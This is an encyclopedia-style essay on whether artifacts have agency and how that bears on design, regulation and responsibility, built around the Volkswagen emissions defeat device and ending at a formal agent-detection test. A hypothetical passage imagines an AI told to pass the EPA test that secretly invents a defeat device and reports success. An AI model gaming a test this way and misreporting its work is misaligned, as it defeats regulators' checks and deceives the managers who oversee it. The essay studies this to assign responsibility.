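# Analysing the agency of artifacts as a basis for research, design and regulation of autonomous technologies

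## What artifact agency is, and why some say it must be analysed first

An artifact is a thing, such as a hammer, thermostat, payroll program or robot, that people make for a purpose. Agency, in its most general sense, is the capacity to act. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether artifacts can have agency, of what kind, and how much. Some of them hold that people should work out what kind of agency a machine has before deciding how to build, test or regulate it, and before assigning blame for what it does.

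### One thermostat, several answers

A household thermostat measures the room's temperature. It switches the furnace on when the temperature falls below the householder's setting and off when the room has warmed up. People who agree on exactly how a thermostat works still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they take agency to require different things.

The dominant view in the philosophy of action since Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963) has been that agency requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls this the standard conception, which holds that a being is an agent if and only if it can act intentionally, and that acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. Agents also do things they never intended, but only by doing something they did intend. If you turn on a light and unintentionally alert a burglar,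 alerting the burglar still counts as your action because you meant to turn on the light.

According to a causal theory that grew out of Davidson's work, an action is intentional because the agent's desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. In Davidson's example of the wrong way, a climber intends to loosen his grip on a rope to rid himself of another man's weight, and the intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His state of mind caused the movement, but he performed no action. Specifying what counts as "the right way" has been the theory's most persistent problem.

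People who agree that agency requires intention can still disagree about whether a thermostat has beliefs and intentions. Most defenders of the causal theory say that a system has them only if it contains internal states that represent the world. Davidson and Anscombe also wanted the system to be able to use those states as premises in reasoning about what to do. A sensor wired to a switch has no such states and does no such reasoning. But Daniel Dennett holds that ascribing mental states is appropriate whenever it helps to predict behaviour, and John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively. On this view, a thermostat might have exactly three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right.

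Computer scientists have mostly required less of an agent. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions. The loosest came from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, where an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that this makes every program an agent if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input and it is idle between runs. A thermostat and a bacterium both qualify. Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat's inclusion as a risk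 of proposing any definition.

Franklin and Graesser allowed an agent's "own agenda" to include goals that a designer put there. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) is stricter. It requires a system to define its own individuality, to be the active source of activity in its environment, and to regulate this activity according to norms. Philosophers call this an account of minimal agency because it describes goal-directed behaviour without assuming that the agent represents its goal. It requires less of an agent's mind than the standard account does, but considerably more of its body. A bacterium qualifies because it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that keep it alive, so the goal of continuing to exist is its own. A thermostat does not qualify because the manufacturer decided where the device begins and ends, the householder supplies the norm, and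 the device lasts just as long in a cold room as in a warm one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this account, artificial systems in general lack even minimal agency.

The bacterium and the thermostat are both agents according to Franklin and Graesser, but only the bacterium is one according to Barandiaran and colleagues. On the usual reading of the standard conception, neither is an agent.

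In a still looser sense, anything that changes something else acts on it. Relational accounts are close to this. They make agency depend on an entity's relations to other people and things, and above all on whether it makes a difference to what others do. A thermostat clearly does, since people in the house stop tending the fire and may start arguing about the setting. A hammer or a speed bump does too, so these accounts exclude very little. Capacity accounts, which base agency on the entity's own capacities, exclude more but need a justification for where they draw the line. Both kinds of account bear on concrete cases such as Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

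Philosophers usually ask which bits of behaviour are actions, such as whether someone raised an arm or the arm merely rose. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, argues that machines cause trouble because this question presupposes an agent. Nobody doubts that healthy adults are agents, but whether a machine can act at all is still an open question that must be settled first. Wong distinguishes two approaches to it, examining the system's architecture and observing its behaviour. According to Wong, AI researchers have mostly done neither, and their standard textbook assumes without argument that AI systems are agents. A sceptic can reply that "the program decided" is like "the volcano destroyed the village", a manner of speaking that doesn't imply agency.

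### Kinds, degrees and autonomy

Causal, intentional, moral and legal agency differ in kind, so having more of one does not amount to having another. A company has legal agency because it can own property and pay fines, whether or not it has a mind. Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ in kind from other agents because a person can want to have a certain desire and to be moved by it. On his account, a creature that only became better at getting what it wanted would not become a person.

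A degree of agency is how much a system has of some graded property, such as the ability to plan. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that its authors updated in July 2026, build their whole account out of degrees. Joyce Chai is a computer scientist and Peter Railton a philosopher, and they decline to look for a canonical definition. They propose seven dimensions instead:

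- representation of the environment, of the system's own state and of the behaviours open to it;
- goal-directedness;
- expectation, meaning the assignment of expected values to possible behaviours;
- decision-making;
- planning and self-monitoring;
- learning from the gap between what the system expected and what happened;
- autonomy, meaning the exercise of the other six more or less independently of outside control.

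Each system then has a profile, a point in a seven-dimensional space. A motion-sensitive light switch has very little agency on these dimensions. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it can swim towards light, avoid threats and find a place to anchor on a reef. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and start itself when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner have some claim to being agents, provided one remembers the limits of each profile. Numerical scales for AI agents extend this idea.

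This picture still allows for kinds, which Chai and Railton suggest might correspond to clusters in the space. That is a weaker notion of kinds than Frankfurt's. Someone still has to decide where each cluster stops, so a lawmaker who needs a cut-off point will have to choose one rather than find one.

The word "autonomy" has two established uses. In engineering and regulation it means the extent to which a system operates without human direction. In moral philosophy it means self-government, which is roughly acting on motives that one endorses or on policies that one has made one's own. A thermostat that runs all winter without human direction is autonomous only in the first sense. Autonomy also differs from automation, which is the use of a machine to do a task that a person would otherwise do. A payroll program automates much clerical work but has little autonomy if a clerk starts each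 run and checks each result. Chai and Railton define autonomy as independence in exercising other capacities, so a high score for autonomy means little if those capacities are slight.

"Agent" is also ambiguous. Franklin and Graesser noticed that some definitions referred to one who acts, and others to one who acts in place of another with permission. An agent in the second sense has a principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. A program that books flights for a customer can be called an agent in both senses, which makes it easy to confuse a claim about what the software can do with a claim about whose act the booking was.

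### Moor's two vacuums

The classic argument for analysing first comes from the philosopher James Moor's 1985 essay *What Is Computer Ethics?*. Computers give people new capabilities, and with them new choices. For many of these choices, no policy exists or the existing ones seem inadequate. Moor called this a policy vacuum. He thought that applying an ethical theory usually fails to fill it, because there is often an underlying conceptual vacuum, in which the people writing the rule do not yet know what sort of thing they are writing it for.

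Moor's example was the protection of computer programs. He claimed that lawmakers cannot formulate a useful policy until they have answered questions such as what a program is and whether its machine-readable version is a copy of the version a programmer can read. If a program is like an idea or an algorithm, nobody owns it. If it is the expression of an idea, the traditional protection is copyright, and if it is a process, a patent. Moor added that the choice of concept also partly settles the facts, because it determines when two programs count as the same program and so, one may add, whether anyone has copied anything.

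Moor did not think that every problem involving a new machine is like this. When a burglar steals office equipment, including computers, the law of theft covers the case and there is no vacuum to fill. He also thought that a good concept is not enough to settle policy. After deciding that software is intellectual property, one still has to ask why intellectual property deserves protection, which is a question about values. His conclusion is therefore narrower than the slogan "analyse first", because only some problems need conceptual work before policy, and one has to show that a given problem is among them.

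Brey (2000) reads Moor as calling for answers to descriptive questions, such as what a computer program is. Yet Moor also wrote of "the conceptualization we pick", which sounds more like choice than discovery. Philosophers now call it conceptual engineering when someone deliberately chooses or changes a concept to serve a purpose. A description of ordinary usage succeeds if it is faithful to how speakers apply the word "agent", while an engineered concept succeeds if it serves its purpose, even if it departs somewhat from ordinary speech.

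Franklin and Graesser were doing conceptual engineering before the label was common. They said they normally avoided arguing about how people should use a word, but they proposed a definition in the hope that it would help researchers communicate more clearly. Most people would never call a thermostat an agent, which is strong evidence against a definition meant to describe usage but only a drawback of an engineered one, to be weighed against its benefits. Franklin and Graesser conceded a more serious drawback, that their class of agents was too large to be useful until someone added further requirements for a particular purpose.

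That concession is a problem for Moor's recommendation that analysis come before policy. If people choose a concept of agency for its use in a rule, they must already have some idea of what the rule is for, so the analysis cannot come entirely before the policy. Ideally the two develop together, but the analyst may instead build the desired conclusion into the definition.

### What the analysis could decide

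The claim that agency must be analysed first contains several claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One reason concerns research and design. Researchers can use a concept of agency to decide what to build and what to measure. Barandiaran and colleagues hoped that a deeper definition would improve scientific modelling, including the creation of artificial agents. Dai (2024) argues in *Beyond Personhood* that much work on ethical AI, for example, assumes a "mechanistic" view, on which an agent takes in information and acts on it. The ideal system would then be a simulator of a perfectly ethical human, which Dai thinks cannot exist. On a rival "volitional" view, an agent decides according to its own desires. On that view, AI systems are not ethical agents, and researchers who test a language model's moral character with questionnaires written for people are measuring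 the wrong thing.

A definition can also fix which systems a rule covers, so one that works well for researchers may be useless for a statute. If a legislature adopted Franklin and Graesser's definition for a law on autonomous agents, the law would apply to thermostats and exempt payroll programs, although a fault in a payroll program can leave thousands of people without wages.

How strict a rule should be depends more on the degree of an artifact's agency than on the kind. Chai and Railton argue that agency is itself a distinctive source of risk. An artificial agent that forms its own sub-goals may form some that its designers never anticipated, and humans have no time to review a decision that a system must make in a split second. If they are right, regulators have a reason to require more testing as a system's autonomy and planning ability increase.

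Finally, an account of agency might help determine who is responsible for harm. Dai borrows three conditions for moral responsibility from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. A machine could meet a modest definition of agency and still fail all three conditions, and Dai argues that AI systems do not qualify as morally responsible. In that case, responsibility must rest with people. Chai and Railton agree that for the near future it seems to lie with the producer or the user. Their hard case is a self-driving vehicle that has passed every applicable safety standard but causes an accident while its human "co-pilot" is taking due care. Such harms, for which no human seems to have had enough knowledge or control to be fairly blamed, are known as responsibility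 gaps.

One objection is that lawmakers may not need a view about agency. They can base a rule on risk, and require testing for any product whose failure could kill someone, or on conduct, and forbid anyone to sell software that cheats on an official inspection. Neither rule mentions agency. Chai and Railton lend the objection some support when they say that AI agents, like other potentially dangerous products, should be subject to standards and testing. People wrote safety standards for such products without first asking whether the products act. Chai and Railton also point out that the law regulates corporations without supposing that a corporation has a unified psyche or moral emotions. Dai analyses agency and concludes that AI is the outcome of political processes and not an ethical agent, but someone could demand an account from the people who build and deploy a system without having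 read that analysis.

Those who want the analysis reply that a rule about risk has to say what makes a system risky, and that operating without human direction is plausibly part of the answer. They also argue that penalising a machine makes sense only if the machine pursues goals that the penalty can set back. This reply is partly right, but it justifies less of the analysis than it may seem to. A regulator who treats autonomy as one risk factor among several can measure its degree without deciding whether the system really acts. Only the proposal to penalise machines directly requires anything like that decision.

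Argument in general terms will not take the matter much further, because it turns on what people needed in order to make particular decisions. For each decision there are four things to find out:

1. Which distinction did someone draw? It may separate agents from everything else, one kind of agency from another, or more of some property from less.
2. Who adopted it? A definition that a parliament, a standards body or a laboratory has taken up is in a different position from one that only other philosophers discuss.
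3. What did it decide: what engineers built or measured, which systems a rule covered, how strict the rule was, or who had to answer for harm?
4. Could the same people have made the decision without it? This is the hardest to establish, and the best evidence is usually a comparable rule or design that someone else produced with no such distinction in hand.

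## The Volkswagen emissions software and rival accounts of agency

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars in the United States with software that cheated emissions tests. The software used sensors to detect when a car was being tested, then adjusted the catalytic converters and valves so that the car emitted less and passed. During ordinary driving it turned this equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose above the legal limit, sometimes to 40 times that limit. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, use the fraud to work out what kind of agency the software had and who was responsible for what it did.

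US law already had a term for such software. The Clean Air Act defines a "defeat device" as one that "bypasses, defeats, or renders inoperative" a required part of a vehicle's emissions controls. Because the definition concerns what the device does to the equipment, a mechanical switch could meet it as well as a program does, and the EPA could apply it without deciding whether either has agency. An account of agency might still help determine who was to blame, which remained in dispute.

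Top managers claimed that the engineers had added the defeat device on their own initiative, because they realised that their engines would never meet the EPA's standards without significant new investment and did not want to bring their superiors bad news. Johnson and Verdicchio took this account from press reports of 2015 and 2016, so it is an allegation. They add that the managers acknowledged setting the engineers' two goals, which were to reach a certain level of performance and to pass the test. If the managers had also created a culture in which engineers feared the consequences of failure, they helped to start the sequence of events even if they never meant to break the law.

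### Causal, intentional and triadic agency

Johnson and Verdicchio distinguish two kinds of agency. An alarm clock that goes off at eight has causal agency, because it brings about a change. A person who tells a friend that it is time to leave has intentional agency, because an intention starts the chain of causes. The defeat device had causal agency but no intentions, so calling it an agent in the intentional sense would be metaphorical. Johnson and Verdicchio knew of nobody who had suggested that the device itself was responsible.

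Neither causal nor intentional agency alone accounts for the whole fraud, because the first leaves out the managers and engineers and the second leaves out what the software contributed. The software helped shape the plan as well as carry it out, since the engineers could form the intention to cheat in this way only because software can recognise a test. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore introduce triadic agency, which belongs to a user, a designer and an artifact together. The user has a goal and delegates the task of achieving it to the designer, who accepts the task and makes an artifact that supplies the causal power the people lack.

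A "user" here is whoever commissions the artifact, so the users of the defeat device were Volkswagen's top managers, not the people who drove the cars, and the designers were the engineers. All three members of the triad (managers, engineers and device) share in the agency that produced the fraud, but only the humans can bear responsibility for it.

The reason for this restriction is practical. Johnson and Verdicchio regard responsibility as a way to get people to behave well. It therefore belongs with those who can make bad outcomes less likely, and blaming a piece of code does not make later code less deceptive.

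Johnson and Verdicchio describe the triad as a heuristic for tracing responsibility. It is a sensible one because it discourages investigators from stopping at the engineer who typed the instructions, when somebody delegated the task and had intentions in doing so. But an investigator who had never heard of triadic agency would also ask who wrote the code, who asked for it and who knew. The triad also leaves out the regulator, whose test the software could detect. They deliberately chose users and designers to address responsibility, which makes the triad more suitable for an inquiry into blame than for a regulator who wants to know why the fraud worked.

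### If an AI had designed the cheat

According to Johnson and Verdicchio, discussions of AI often shift from causal to intentional agency. Researchers call a program an agent because it has effects. When they speculate about the future, they describe AI systems with drives, interests, goals and intentions, without explaining how computation would produce them. The word "agent" stays the same, so the change of meaning is easy to miss. Johnson and Verdicchio think this shift leads to unrealistic predictions and makes it seem natural that responsibility might pass from people to machines.

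Johnson and Verdicchio test their own view by changing the Volkswagen case. In their version, the company replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and gives it the goal of passing the EPA's test without making the car more expensive. The AI reports success, but the EPA later finds that the AI has invented essentially the same defeat device. The AI now occupies the designer's place in the triad, but they argue that it still has only causal agency and so can be neither malicious nor negligent. Only the managers have intentions, so questions about responsibility begin with them.

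Because people also made the AI, there is a further triad in which the managers are again the users, human software engineers are the designers, and the engineers' programming tools are the artifacts. The managers may have asked for a system that would solve problems whether or not the solutions were legal. Or they may have asked for a law-abiding system and been ignored by the engineers, or the engineers may never have asked whether the system would work under legal constraints. Who is at fault, and for what, depends on which of these happened.

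Finally, Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a triad with no humans, in which a superintelligence sets the goal, designs the solution and is the solution. They would trace its history back to a triad that included humans, and ask whether those people had delegated goals to a machine without adequately limiting its behaviour. They accept that this might be difficult, and that negligence would be easier to establish than malice.

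Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that an AI cannot have intentions is the weakest part of their argument. They state that computation and intention differ in nature, but concede that they have no decisive evidence against computationalism, the view that a mental state could be computational. The transition from causal to intentional agency could be legitimate under McCarthy's more permissive standard for ascribing beliefs, though Johnson and Verdicchio do establish that it needs an argument.

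Their conclusion about responsibility is more secure, because it depends mostly on what responsibility is for. As long as penalties change how managers behave but not how software behaves, there is reason to direct them at managers. That would change if an AI could be deterred. Finding a human at the start of the chain also does not establish that the human was at fault. A manager who told the AI to obey the law and had it tested carefully might be neither malicious nor negligent. Johnson and Verdicchio deliberately leave the final allocation of responsibility open, so they show whom to question but not that anyone is culpable. This matters more than it did in 2018, because programs that write code to reach a stated goal are now in ordinary use.

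Johnson addresses such cases more directly with Merel Noorman in Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017). They deny that responsibility gaps are an inevitable result of complex technology. If companies release systems for which nobody can fairly answer, that will be because people decided to trust a learning algorithm and to do without any practice for assigning responsibility. Their guiding principle is that responsibility for the behaviour of artificial agents resides with human beings, and they add four recommendations:

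- People should understand an artificial agent as a sociotechnical system, meaning a network of artifacts and social practices, and not as software alone.
- Developers and others should deal with responsibility in the early stages of development, before design decisions rule out some ways of assigning it.
- Anyone who claims that a system is autonomous should specify in what respect. A drone that can take off and land by itself is very far from one that chooses targets.
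- Those involved should think of responsibility as a set of practices, such as job descriptions, training, codes of ethics and legal procedures, which tell people what others expect of them and what follows if they fail.

Johnson and Noorman address their recommendations to journalists, financiers and managers as well as to engineers and policy makers. They developed the recommendations in a project funded by the US National Science Foundation and revised them after a workshop with experts in 2013. Their most concrete advice concerns early development. For example, designers can build a recorder into a vehicle so that investigators can reconstruct an accident and decide who is accountable. In the imagined Volkswagen case, the equivalent would be a record of the goals managers gave the AI and any limits they set. A legislature could require such a record without deciding whether the AI has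 intentions.

### Agency at a level of abstraction

Johnson and Verdicchio give their own verdict on the Volkswagen case. The other verdicts in this section come from applying more general accounts of agency to it. Two of these accounts appeared before the fraud came to light, and their authors might not accept every step of the application.

Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer has chosen to take into account. For example, a buyer may record how many owners a car has had, while a mechanic looking at the same car records the condition of its engine. At a given level, something is an agent if it is interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (in the sense that it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable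 (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

Whether the defeat device looks adaptable depends on the level at which it is observed. An observer who measures speed and exhaust gases in the laboratory and on the road, but cannot see the code, finds that the same speed produces clean exhaust on one occasion and dirty exhaust on another. To this observer, the system looks adaptable, as if the car had changed the rule that connects driving to emissions. An engineer who can read the code and the sensor data sees one fixed rule with two branches, one for tests and one for everything else. The software switches between them in response to the sensors. At the engineer's level, it is therefore interactive but not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

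Floridi and Sanders also define morality relative to a level of abstraction, as a threshold on the features observed at that level. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. They think this is especially informative for software whose observable features are numbers, as emissions are. If the legal limit is the threshold, a car respects it every time when an inspector observes it only in the laboratory, but violates it regularly when road measurements are included. The fraud worked because the official test used a level of abstraction that left out emissions on the road.

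The practical lesson is that regulators should measure what cars emit on the road. This is good advice, but it depends little on the concept of an agent. The rule is meant to limit emissions from cars in use, so regulators should measure those emissions even if the software met none of the three criteria for agency.

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable if it is the source of a morally good or bad action, and responsible if it is a fit object of praise or blame, which is usually taken to require mental states. This distinction allows for a "mind-less morality", in which an artificial agent can do evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. If the defeat device qualified as an agent at some level, an investigator could hold it accountable for the pollution, and correct or delete it, without supposing that it deserved punishment.

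This leaves the position of the engineers unclear. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents. It considers whether an agent that alters its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer would no longer be responsible for what it does, and concludes that the designer remains responsible. The defeat device is a much easier case because it did not alter its own programming, so its makers cannot claim that it developed in a way they had not foreseen.

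### Moral factors instead of moral agents

One can give artifacts a role in ethics without calling them agents. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, defends the traditional concept of a moral agent as a being that can reason about right and wrong, that others expect to behave morally, and that is responsible for what it does. He agrees with his opponents that one should judge a concept by its usefulness. A good concept draws attention to some important features without hiding others. Calling artifacts moral agents draws attention to how they shape conduct, which moral theorists have largely overlooked. But it hides the fact that only some agents have reasons for what they do. People can argue with an engineer, threaten him or ask him to justify himself, but they can only redesign or remove a speed bump.

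Brey also criticises an earlier view of Johnson's. In 2004 she and Thomas Powers argued that artifacts have intentional states because their designers have directed them at things in the world. A speed bump is an agent on that view and a pothole is not, although both slow cars down. Brey replies that the speed bump has what the philosopher John Searle called derived intentionality. Its connection with cars comes from the intentions of designers and traffic controllers, and the bump has no intentions of its own. One can say the same of the Volkswagen software, because the people who wrote it directed it at the EPA's test.

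Brey offers "structural ethics" in place of moral agents. It is the study of how whole networks of people and things produce good or bad outcomes. A moral factor is anything in a network that helps to determine a moral outcome or influences someone's moral behaviour. A factor is positive or negative relative to a moral principle, and intentional or accidental. For example, oil on a road is an intentional negative factor if someone poured it there to cause a crash, and an accidental one if it leaked from a lorry.

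The defeat device was an intentional negative factor relative to the principle that cars should not poison the air. A faulty sensor that happened to disable the same equipment would have been an accidental negative factor. A regulator needs this distinction because it separates fraud from a defect, but the distinction lies in the devices' histories, and the two might behave identically. To tell them apart, an investigator has to find out what people meant to do, and analysing the device's own agency cannot replace that inquiry.

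Structural ethics also has a prescriptive part, which concerns how to rearrange a network so that it produces better results. Brey's example is a camera system in a public place, where protecting privacy depends on the software, the operators and their training, the rules they follow, and who can enter the room where the images appear. Applied to Volkswagen, the same approach would cover the design of the emissions test, inspectors' access to the code, and the position of an engineer who has to report that a goal is impossible. It covers more than the triad because it includes the regulator.

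Brey disagrees with Floridi and Sanders, arguing that moral agency has always been closely connected with responsibility, so a moral agent without responsibility needs another name. He suggests "quasi-moral agent" for advanced systems that can weigh moral considerations but cannot deserve blame. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides deny that present artifacts are responsible. But the choice of word could matter if a court or parliament adopted "agent" and readers assumed it implied responsibility.

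### Representation without a mind

All the accounts so far deny that the software is responsible, most of them because it has no mind. *Machine agency and representation*, by Cibralic and Mattingly, disputes that reasoning. Critics often argue that AI systems cannot be agents because they lack mental representations. Cibralic and Mattingly reply that the usual accounts of representation include requirements that explaining action does not need, such as that representations be mental. They keep only the features needed to explain action. On their account, representation is whatever a thermostat is doing with its thermometer, and the thermostat is disposed to act as long as the reading is outside a certain range.

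By this standard, the Volkswagen software represented the test, because it was disposed to keep the emissions equipment running as long as its sensor readings matched a test rather than an ordinary journey. Cibralic and Mattingly hold that minimal representation is enough to attribute actions to AI systems, along with ownership of those actions and responsibility for them. If this extends to software as simple as the defeat device, "the software cheated the test" could be literally true.

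Attributing the action to the software need not excuse the company. Cibralic and Mattingly distinguish finding someone responsible from holding someone responsible. Finding someone responsible means determining which agent is in fact responsible, and they want to settle this before tackling the responsibility gap. People hold someone responsible by imposing penalties or demanding an explanation. One could find that the software performed the action and still hold only Volkswagen and its staff to account, but the finding would then have no effect on the penalty. A regulator who knows that the software switched off the equipment, and knows who installed the software, already has what a prosecution needs from this part of the inquiry.

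The minimal notion also has a rival in Shea's *Representation and Agency*, which contrasts two approaches to AI agency. Instrumentalists find representations wherever behaviour shows a certain pattern, while realists look for real internal representations of particular kinds. Shea argues that realist explanations should also require some unity of purpose. The defeat device is a good test of this requirement because the software worked towards low emissions in the laboratory and towards something else on the road. Both behaviours served the company's purpose of selling a car that performed well and appeared clean, so the software probably fails the requirement if the unifying purpose has to be the system's own.

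### Agency as impact

In *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance*, Soltanzadeh (2024) argues that searching for the capacity that defines agency is a mistake, at least for governing technology. He accepts that capacity accounts suit theories of human rights, where a person's degree of influence should not matter, but gives three reasons why they fail when people and machines work together.

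Soltanzadeh makes three points against rules that require a human overseer, including those based on "meaningful human control", the idea that people should keep a significant role in what autonomous systems do. First, some of the capacities that supposedly make humans special belong to a person and a tool in combination. A doctor with an ultrasound machine can reach judgements that neither could reach alone, so one cannot always trace a decision to an individual. Second, tools can weaken the capacities these rules rely on, because people come to trust automated advice over their own senses and lose skills they no longer practise. Third, an operator who can reason and intervene can also get tired, frightened or bored, and there is no guarantee which of these will determine what happens.

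The objections work against a regulator who puts a human beside a machine and assumes the human will pay attention. They are weaker against capacity accounts as theories of agency, because defining an agent as a being that can act intentionally does not imply that agents are always alert. The evidence about tiredness and automation shows that this capacity predicts performance poorly, which is a reason to test how people and machines perform together.

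Soltanzadeh instead defines agents as entities that have an impact that people experience and that plays a role in their activities. This excludes an asteroid that strikes a planet outside our galaxy. An agent need not have a mind. In his reading, Bruno Latour and other relational theorists attribute agency only to a whole network of people and things. Soltanzadeh objects that this is useless for holding individuals to account, and that every network is part of a larger one. He therefore recognises agency at several levels. In an air-defence unit, the radar is an agent because it affects what the operator believes. The operator and radar together are an agent because they affect the commander, and the whole unit is an agent because it affects other forces.

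Agency also comes in degrees, which depend on how much impact an entity has and through which of six channels:

1. Goal setting: forming the intentions that a system of people and machines serves.
2. Sensation: gathering information, as a radar or a medical scanner does.
3. Evaluation: interpreting the information, as a doctor or a diagnostic program does.
4. Action: changing the state of things, with or without an intention.
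5. Design: determining what users can do and how they have to work with the machine.
6. Regulation: setting norms, from a manager's instructions to binding law.

People have traditionally treated goal setting as the most powerful channel, but Soltanzadeh argues that AI can change this. If a commander simply follows a target-identification system's recommendation, the system has the higher degree of agency even though the commander gives the command.

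The Volkswagen case fits the channels well. The managers set the goals and the engineers worked through design. The software had an impact by sensation when it read the sensors, by evaluation when it classified the situation as a test, and by action when it adjusted the valves. Regulation, in the form of the Clean Air Act, had little influence until the EPA discovered the device. Soltanzadeh argues that, in general, legal norms have more impact when there are effective ways to attribute responsibility and enforce the result. The channels provide a fuller list of places to intervene than the triad does, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether the software had more agency than the engineers, because Soltanzadeh gives no method for comparing impacts through different channels.

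His account is also ambiguous about hidden devices. He writes that something is an agent because people perceive it as one, but also that the criterion is the role it plays in their activities and decisions. Before 2015 the defeat device influenced officials who did not know it existed. It was therefore an agent all along if influence is enough, but became one only after its discovery if people must perceive it as an agent. On the second reading, the account would not help anyone look for the next such device.

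#### Two doctors and a die

Soltanzadeh uses an ultrasound machine to illustrate the role of context. One doctor disregards the images and relies on her own judgement, so the machine has no impact on the diagnosis and is not an agent. When the same patient visits another doctor, the machine produces the same images, but this doctor bases his diagnosis on them, so the machine is an agent.

This is a problem for any rule that applies before a product reaches its users. An official approving the machine cannot know which doctor will buy it. If the rule required extra testing for agents, the official could not tell whether the machine needed it, and the machine's status as an agent might change from one appointment to the next. Soltanzadeh does not propose such a rule, but he offers his account as a foundation for governing technology, and much of that governance takes place before anyone uses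 the product.

The official could instead predict how doctors will use the machine. Soltanzadeh lends this some support by observing that people usually put complex machines to the use their designers intended, which they learn from manuals and training. But the prediction would rest on what the machine can do and how doctors tend to respond to it. The rule would then depend on capacities again, and Soltanzadeh concedes that an entity cannot have an impact for which it lacks the capacity. A status that depends on use works better in duties that begin after deployment. For instance, a health authority could require hospitals to check how often doctors overrule a diagnostic system, and to intervene if they have stopped doing so.

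The ban on defeat devices avoids the difficulty in another way, by referring to what a device does to the emissions controls. Someone with access to the code and the car can in principle establish this before the first sale.

Soltanzadeh accepts that even a die is an agent when someone rolls it to decide what to wear. This conflicts with ordinary usage, but he is openly doing conceptual engineering. Counting the die as an agent does little harm if the purpose is to explain how a decision came about. If a hospital allocated beds by rolling dice, the procedure would be worth investigating, and a description of it should include the dice.

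Defining agents this broadly becomes a problem when a rule gives agents special treatment. If the category includes dice, ultrasound machines and surgeons, an official cannot use it to decide which of them to inspect, and must rely entirely on the degrees and channels. Brey's category of moral factors is just as broad, since it includes potholes, but people are unlikely to infer that a factor deserves blame. Calling something an agent does invite that inference, and Soltanzadeh leaves open whether those who bear responsibility must be agents. In the hospital example, an inquiry would summon the person who decided to use dice.

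### Verdicts on the Volkswagen software

The accounts differ on whether the software was an agent, but none of them absolves the company. Their practical advice overlaps, and the measures that would have made the fraud harder, such as road tests and access to the code, do not depend on whether the software was an agent. Only the first verdict in the table comes directly from its source. The other verdicts and most of the advice come from applying the accounts to the case.

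| Account | Verdict on the software | Advice to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Verdicchio: triadic agency | A causal agent and part of the triad; only humans are responsible (authors' verdict) | Ask who set the goals and who wrote the code |
| Floridi and Sanders: levels of abstraction | May look like an agent from outside, but not to someone who can read the code (applied) | Include emissions on the road among the things measured |
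| Brey: structural ethics | An intentional negative moral factor, not a moral agent (applied) | Redesign the network, including the test itself |
| Cibralic and Mattingly: minimal representation | Represented the test, so the cheating may have been its action (applied) | Settle who is in fact responsible before deciding whom to hold responsible |
| Soltanzadeh: agency as impact | An agent through sensation, evaluation and action, if unnoticed influence counts (applied) | Examine all six channels, and back legal duties with enforcement |

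## Formal tests for whether a system is an agent

None of the accounts of agency in the Volkswagen case includes a procedure for deciding whether the software is an agent. Philosophers judge whether it fits a definition, and they may disagree. Since 2018, some computer scientists, many of them at the AI company DeepMind, have tried to replace that judgement with a calculation. Several started from Dennett's predictive standard for ascribing mental states, because statistical methods can be used to test whether one description predicts better than another.

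### Agents and devices

Dennett contrasts two ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from its make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) turned this contrast into a test.

Their examples show how such a test should classify systems. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. By contrast, a mechanical description of the neural network that picks moves in DeepMind's go program AlphaGo is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is below the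 setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

The test takes in a record of a system's inputs and outputs and returns the probability that the system is an agent. A device, in this setting, is a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs. An agent is a goal together with a tendency to choose whatever serves it. The observer starts with a list of possible devices, works out how probable the recorded outputs would be if each device had produced them, and takes a weighted average over the list. The same calculation over a list of possible goals gives an average for agents. Bayes' rule then combines these averages, which statisticians call likelihoods, with the probabilities that the observer gave to "agent" and "device" beforehand:

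$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})+P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{device})\,P(\text{device})}$$

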